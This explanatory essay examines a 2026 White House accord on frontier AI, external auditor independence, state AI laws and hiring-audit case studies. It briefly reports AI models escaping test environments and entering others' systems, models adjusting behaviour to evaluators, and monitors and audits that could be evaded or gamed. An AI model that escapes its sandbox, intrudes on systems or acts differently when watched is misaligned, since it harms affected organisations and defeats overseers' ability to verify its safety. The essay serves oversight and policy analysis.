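On 29 September 2026, executives from six AI companies met President Trump at the White House and signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to bring in outside auditors for their most advanced models, but there were no agreed rules for the auditors to apply. FedRAMP's assessors, by contrast, check cloud services against rules that the government wrote.

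Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both sell other developers' models to federal agencies through their cloud services and can add their own filters, so an auditor working for the developer might never see the version an agency uses.

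### The four layers

The accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of "controls and audits". The wording of these layers appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

Each company must first have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

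For the third layer, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord's language on hacking followed several incidents at the companies that signed it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models got out of their test environments. The accord requires monitoring "during training and deployment", which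 a company could read as excluding the tests in between. The promise that models will not hack has no such limit, so it should also cover tests.

Under the accord, the external auditor checks a company's controls but does not have to test the model itself. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring an evaluator to attack its model and see what goes wrong, or by hiring a firm that only checks whether staff followed the company's procedures.

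### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Mascellino reported. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but under the order a federal document could use the term for a tool that sorts benefit claims.

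An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the 2020 and 2022 laws behind OMB's guidance still refer to "artificial intelligence." OMB's 2024 and 2025 memoranda also use this older term. Vendors therefore have to search for both the older and newer terms to find federal testing requirements.

### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". By December the administration had a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published on X on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines given below.

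| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

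The companies have to announce their roadmaps and hire auditors, but a company could meet the December deadline without telling the public whom it had hired.

The order of the deadlines also creates a problem, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The auditor could usefully spend that month pointing out weaknesses in the draft standards, but if it helps to write them, it will later be judging its own work.

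The board committee may also start work too late to choose the auditor. American law makes the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for hiring and paying the outside financial auditor, so that the managers whose accounts are under review do not control the appointment. Under the accord, the committee receives the auditor's reports but does not have to appoint the auditor. Unless a company already has a suitable committee, its managers will probably have signed the auditor's contract before the committee first meets.

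### What the accord leaves open

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article, Desai (2026) welcomed the accord but objected that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties to the developer and have their work reviewed by outsiders.

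Desai's firm, Schellman, would gain from rules like these because it already has accreditation and some competitors do not. Her account of the gap is still accurate. The accord uses the word "independent" without defining it, so a firm that designed a developer's controls last year could call itself independent today. Desai also concedes that firms like hers lack some of the necessary skills. Assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, and she thinks an assessment needs both.

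The accord also lets each company set its own standard. Suppose two developers each have a monitor meant to stop a model from reaching systems outside its test environment. An auditor stages 200 escape attempts at each company and counts how many that company's monitor stops.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own standard | Stop at least 90% | Stop at least 99% |
| Staged attempts stopped | 184 of 200 (92%) | 194 of 200 (97%) |
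| Audit result | Operating as intended | Not operating as intended |
| Expected escapes in 500 real attempts | About 40 | About 15 |

Developer A passes and Developer B fails, although B's monitor lets through fewer than half as many escapes as A's. Neither auditor has made a mistake. A customer who sees only the results would choose the wrong company, so developers have a reason to set themselves easy standards. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, which could solve the problem if they settle on specific numbers.

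The commitments also do not specify what the auditor may see. Staging escape attempts requires access to the test environment, the monitoring records and the engineers who run them, but a company could offer only documents and a few interviews. After the signing, Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He was praising the companies for policing themselves, but if he is right about the difficulty, an outside auditor will need extensive access and a lot of time to reach a sound conclusion.

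Monitoring is harder still for models that anyone can download, such as some published by Meta and Nvidia. Once someone runs a copy on their own computers, the developer cannot monitor what it does, so an auditor has no monitoring to examine.

The company hires and presumably pays its auditor, so it can look for a lenient one, as cloud providers and defence contractors can. But the accord does not assign any public body to accredit auditors or review their conclusions.

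The auditor reports to the board committee, and the four commitments do not require anyone to publish the findings, so customers may learn only what the company decides to tell them. The committee's independence may also vary by company. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

The audits also have no completion deadline, as Stan pointed out. A company that hires an auditor in December 2026 and receives the report in 2028 would have met every deadline so far. The accord says companies must fix the problems the auditors find, but the four commitments do not specify how quickly or whether they may release the model in the meantime.

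### Enforcement

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump announced no way of enforcing it. A company that misses a deadline may face criticism from the White House or in the press, but the accord itself imposes no fine.

Other laws could still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised an audit it never had. However, Trump named only the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. Investors can also sue a publicly traded company over a materially false statement, so a company takes a legal risk if it falsely tells shareholders that its safeguards passed an independent audit.

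Lawsuits over actual harm don't depend on the accord. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its products could expose it to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that legal liability and regulation are the only way to reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

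### The case for voluntary commitments

The best argument for the accord is speed. Congress has been unable to agree on AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. The companies promised to have auditors in place about three months after signing. A statute would probably have taken much longer, and its technical requirements might have been out of date by the time it took effect.

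Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that innovation includes work on making models safer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

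Companies sometimes hold back without a legal order. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "pacing" its progress. But companies can also choose to proceed despite such concerns. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach.

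If that report is right, OpenAI had staff who could see the danger but no way for their warnings to affect its decisions. The accord's internal team would be in the same position if it reported only to the executives who wanted to release the model. The board committee is a more promising remedy, since the auditors and the people running the controls report to it. The committee would work best if staff could reach it without their managers' permission.

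Some of the four steps also repeat what the companies already do or have promised, as Rugaber and colleagues noted. The accord will most affect companies that have never let an outsider examine their controls. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

Critics doubt that the companies will do enough before then. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned placing "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) accepts a role for voluntary self-regulation, but only if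 binding enforcement or federal oversight supports it.

Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, went further in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside internal evaluation and assessment by qualified third parties, with outside scrutiny increasing with the risk. Such a mandate would burden the leading companies most, so it might affect Microsoft's competitors more than Microsoft. But it would also fix a weakness of the accord, which lets a company stop cooperating when an audit becomes inconvenient.

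### The promises of 2023

The White House had obtained similar promises before. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told President Biden they would put their models through internal and external red-teaming. Nvidia made the same commitments that September. Of the six companies that signed Trump's accord, only xAI had not made the 2023 commitments.

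Outsiders do different work under the two documents. A red team may find a failure that the accord's auditors could miss because none of the company's safeguards covers it. But a red team usually studies one model for a limited time, whereas an audit of controls can show whether the company would notice problems in its next model too. A developer that took both sets of promises seriously would pay for both red teaming and an audit of its controls.

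*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to rate how well sixteen companies kept the eight earlier commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

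The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its model weights well but didn't say so could still score zero for security. The study therefore can't show how often companies broke their commitments, but it does show that outsiders could not confirm much of what the companies had promised, two years after the first of them made the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish enough detail for others to verify each commitment. Trump's accord does not require such disclosure for the external audits, so researchers who repeat the study in 2028 could have the same difficulty.

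### What state law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, can already make some promises about outside assessment enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

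SB 53 does not require an audit. An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The Act also does not define an independent assessor, so a company could describe a consultant with close ties to it as a third party.

But California law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework says that an external auditor will examine its controls every year, skipping a year would break California law as well as the company's promise to Trump. The same penalty can apply to materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A cautious company might respond by promising less, for example that it "may engage external experts where appropriate", which would be almost impossible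 to violate.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's deadline for hiring auditors. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws, so developers cannot be sure how long these duties will last.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements its law will affect how governments elsewhere regulate AI. Five of the six companies that signed the accord are headquartered in California. If state officials insisted on specific descriptions of outside assessments, the companies would have a reason to settle the accord's open questions about scope and access, because vague descriptions could bring a legal challenge.

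### Federal purchases

The accord's four commitments and December deadlines do not make an external audit a condition of selling to the government, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company could miss every deadline and still compete for federal contracts on the same terms, unless an agency required an audit in its solicitation.

An agency that did so would need to be more precise than the accord. A requirement that bidders be "signatories in good standing" would exclude Microsoft and Amazon, along with every small developer, and would not show that anyone had finished an audit. The agency would learn more by asking for the auditor's report, including which model and safeguards the auditor examined, what it left out, and any business ties between the auditor and the company. Desai recommends that executives ask similar questions when they choose an AI vendor. She also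 warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers.

The report would cover only some of what an agency wants to know. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people navigate government services. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said people might soon be able to use it to apply for a first passport entirely online. An audit under the accord could show the government whether the underlying model's developer would notice if the model tried to break into another system, but not whether the chatbot gives passport applicants the right instructions.

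## Proposed standards for independent AI auditors

Two non-binding proposals from 2026 try to define the independence that the White House accord leaves undefined. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described four levels of audit for the leading developers, with rules on who may carry them out. In September, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) set out a method for grading how independent a particular audit is.

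### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. They also want audits to cover the whole company, because a developer may manage the risks of its best-known product while a riskier internal version goes unexamined. A developer may also supply a government agency with a version whose guardrails differ from those of the public product, so an audit of the public product could mislead the agency.

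| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Differences between written policy and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Part of the models' internal workings; samples of training and test logs; safety records; staff from several departments | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
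| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; sites, at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 in the near term for the most advanced ones. Auditors had already tried level 1 when the paper came out. Level 3 was very difficult at the time and level 4 was infeasible, and the paper called for research on both. Its cost figures are loose estimates.

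At level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and can't tell whether staff follow the written policy. Checking a company's controls properly under the accord would require an audit closer to level 2, which takes months.

### Who may audit, and who pays

Most of the paper's independence rules concern money. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the developer. The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they owned. People moving between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. The firm would have to keep its consulting separate from its auditing and avoid depending on any one client.

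The last rule may be hard to follow. Other professions often limit the fees from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total, and Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors would need a higher limit. A firm whose only clients were the six companies that signed the accord, each paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. A large accounting firm could easily meet either limit, but it may know less about AI.

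Under the paper's proposed standards, an auditor's fee must never depend on the findings. The paper also proposes standard contract terms on access, independence and reporting, to make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient firm. From level 3 upward, someone other than the developer must pay. The paper calls for progress on alternative ways of paying by the end of 2026, which is also the accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

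The paper also proposes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies. The new body could withdraw a firm's accreditation. Governments would add audit requirements to their purchasing rules, with the strictest for uses such as health and defence. Several contributors, including some from Apollo Research and the evaluator METR, work for organisations that could gain business from such requirements. However, the paper argues for outside payment, which would be less comfortable for audit firms too.

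### Grading independence on three scales

An outside auditor may still share the vendor's blind spots or rely on records the vendor can change. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol therefore grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. They wrote it for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: which AI components do the two sides share? | Evidence: who could alter the records? |
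|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party reviews itself | The same model, prompts, filters and hosting | The system describes its own conduct |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | A different vendor, model family and tools; at most a shared cloud | Nobody, after an outside witness has recorded a signed copy |
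| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI components | Nobody, even beforehand, because secure hardware certifies how the records arose |

The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade, because someone seeking an undeserved good result needs only one weak point. For example, if the vendor can rewrite the logs, an honest auditor with excellent software can still reach the wrong conclusion.

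Suppose an agency's chatbot answers questions about benefits and can open a claimant's file and change an address. An outside firm audits the chatbot, but it uses the vendor's own model to judge the chatbot's answers and relies for evidence on logs that the vendor stores and can edit.

The firm's principal grade is 2 if the vendor pays. It is arguably 3 if the agency appoints and pays the firm and the contract guarantees access. The substrate grade is 0 because the chatbot and its judge are the same model. If that model has learned an out-of-date rule about which documents claimants need, the chatbot will give the wrong advice and the judge will approve it. The evidence grade is 1 because the vendor can edit the logs, although the chatbot can't. The audit's overall grade is 0 whether the vendor or the agency pays.

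### How much a shared model costs

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a method from reliability engineering to estimate how often the chatbot and its judge miss the same fault. Let *g* be the chance that both miss a fault for a shared reason, and *q* the chance that each misses it independently when no shared reason applies. Both miss it with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*². If each misses 10% of faults overall, and 90% of those misses have a shared reason, then *g* is 9% and *q* is about 1.1%. Both then miss about 9% of all faults, so the judge catches only about one in ten of the faults the chatbot misses.

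| Substrate grade | Share of misses with a common cause | Faults caught, per 1,000 the chatbot missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99 |
| 1 | 70% | 290 |
| 2 | 46% | 509 |
| 3 | 5% | 859 |

They also assume that an auditor paid by the vendor reports 90% of what it catches, so about 89 of the 1,000 faults would reach the agency. Those 89 would include none of the faults erased from the logs.

Only the 46% figure draws on a measurement of AI systems, a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. The other figures are assumptions, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers in them.

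The agency could raise the audit's grade without changing firms. If the firm judged the answers with another vendor's model and tools, the grade would rise to 1, and the logs would then be the weak point. If the vendor also had to send a signed record of every conversation to an outside witness, the grade would rise to 2. A cheaper option is for agency staff to check a sample of answers by hand, which would improve the audit because a person shares none of the model's components.

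The single grade can mislead, as its inventors acknowledge. In their model, an agency's own team that uses unrelated software and certified records gets a grade of 1 but finds at least 52% of missed faults of every type. An outside firm with grades of 2 on all three scales finds as few as 46% of missed faults of some types. An agency should therefore request all three grades. The comparison also counts against equating independence with hiring an outsider, as OMB's critics sometimes do. Britain's 2026 risk guidance for public-sector AI has the same gap as OMB's rules, since it calls for testers from outside the project team but does not address which model they use.

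### How common independent audits are

Few published audit methods would score well on these scales. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that cover the system around the model as well as the model itself, and found 58. Most had no external, independent auditor. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, often because only insiders had access to the data or the model. Fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification, and about two-thirds proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so it missed recent work and probably much commercial auditing.

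Government rules show a similar preference for self-assessment. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in places that have no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union, Japan and Brazil. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party; some offer a choice, so the counts overlap. Only six are in binding law.

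The survey leaves out the United States and counts provisions regardless of how many companies each affects, so 90 out of 136 can't be read as the share of AI systems that developers check themselves. More tellingly, most provisions name a kind of test without setting a threshold or defining failure. Where governments call for outside testers, they have usually borrowed the idea from financial supervision or data protection. Schwab and colleagues also found that, of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the European Union has given that body power to act on its findings.

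### An audit of a public employment agency

Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the whole process, from the employer's vacancy to the shortlist, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

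Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. If the rest were men, women were hired at about 93% of the men's rate. American employers often treat a rate below 80% as a warning sign, so the agency would have passed by that standard.

The detailed records showed a wider gap between women and men than the total did. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, so the women's rate was 79% of the men's. For full-time jobs it was 76%. Women and men did equally well for the lowest-paid jobs, which helped hide the gap in the total. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

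These findings required years of internal records, which a test of the software alone would not have provided. But TalentClue did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, even to Barcelona Activa, and the agency's analysts kept no record of the search terms they used. Galdón-Clavell therefore couldn't tell whether the software, the analysts or the mix of applicants had caused the gaps. The records also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, which might explain part of the gaps.

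An independent auditor can examine only what its contract covers. This audit's funding restricted it to bias and fairness, so it did not measure privacy or reliability.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the city's rules define the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must at least compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. The required comparisons don't include age, so a tool that put older applicants at a disadvantage could pass.

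The rules leave most other decisions to the auditor, including how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors can build the test data in several ways and get very different results. The rules bar auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but this covers only the principal on the scales described above. The duty to have an audit falls on employers, who usually rent the software, so the auditor may have no direct access to the vendor's system or training data.

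Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Federal agencies have a similar choice under OMB's "principal basis" test.

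For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers might have broken the law, used no such software, or concluded that the law didn't cover theirs, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The study calls this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 80%. The law doesn't require a passing score, but an employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, because publishing it could invite a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for a violation, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The good results are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

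The city's own checks were also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violators, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

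Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest what they call a modest change to the law, adding minimum grades for substrate and evidence. This would improve the audits that employers commission but wouldn't affect employers who decide they don't need an audit. Judging by the counts, those employers seem to be the larger problem.

### Why standards are hard to set

An audit can go out of date within days because developers often change models, filters and prompts. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate name the version and settings it covers, and lapse when either changes materially. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, examine new releases as they happened, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically in between. The proposal's weak point is that there is no agreement on how large a change should count as material, and a certificate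 that lapsed after every small update would almost never be valid.

Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. A company could lose its business if its model were stolen, and some test questions could help someone make a weapon. Auditors can work at the company's offices on monitored computers, or inside a secure computing environment that shows them results without letting them copy the model. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

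Even generous access may not help auditors if it consists mainly of files. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could publish their findings, though the company could remove sensitive material. Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, warned that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may start to see things as the company does. Edwards also expected disputes over what to remove. Under the January paper's proposal, the full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, who could then check what the company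 had left out of the shorter public version.

Few experts are independent of developers, and many hold shares in one. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees advise on narrow technical questions, under a lead auditor who has no such ties and takes responsibility for the whole report. Firms could also work together, with one supplying AI specialists and another people who know how to examine records. These arrangements are a reasonable compromise if the report discloses each person's ties and the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it.

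Finally, developers can train a model to pass any test they have seen. Auditors can keep their questions secret, replace them regularly, and have the developer promise not to store them or train on them. They can also plant distinctive text among the questions. If a later model reproduces it, the developer has probably broken the promise. Changing the questions makes results harder to compare from year to year, so auditors should keep the subject and the pass mark fixed. Secrecy is less effective against a model that adapts to whoever seems to be asking. In August, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models do this. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

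### What official standards would settle

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's procedures for developing or using AI. Its role is similar to that of the inspection standard used to accredit FedRAMP and CMMC assessors. An agency could settle who may certify by requiring a certificate from a body that meets ISO/IEC 42006. As with FedRAMP and CMMC, the certificate wouldn't show that a company's chatbot gives good advice. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that the standard covers impartiality but not shared models or alterable logs. The audit of the benefits chatbot could therefore satisfy the standard's impartiality rules and still get a grade of 0.

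AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum recommends for evaluating frontier models, deals more directly with testing. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their payment should not depend on results. It also protects their freedom to choose methods. Developers and evaluators can write these terms into their contracts now.

NIST has been drafting a general standard for AI testing, as part of a project in which it writes early drafts for standards bodies to finish. Such a standard could define common terms and the basic steps for planning, running and reporting a test, which would make results from different laboratories easier to compare. Each buyer would still decide what counts as passing.

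Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, introduced the VET AI Act in 2024. The bill would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for assurance, covering both developers' checks on their own systems and checks by outsiders. These guidelines could give "independent" a common meaning across the government. A vendor would have to follow them only if an agency put them in the vendor's contract.
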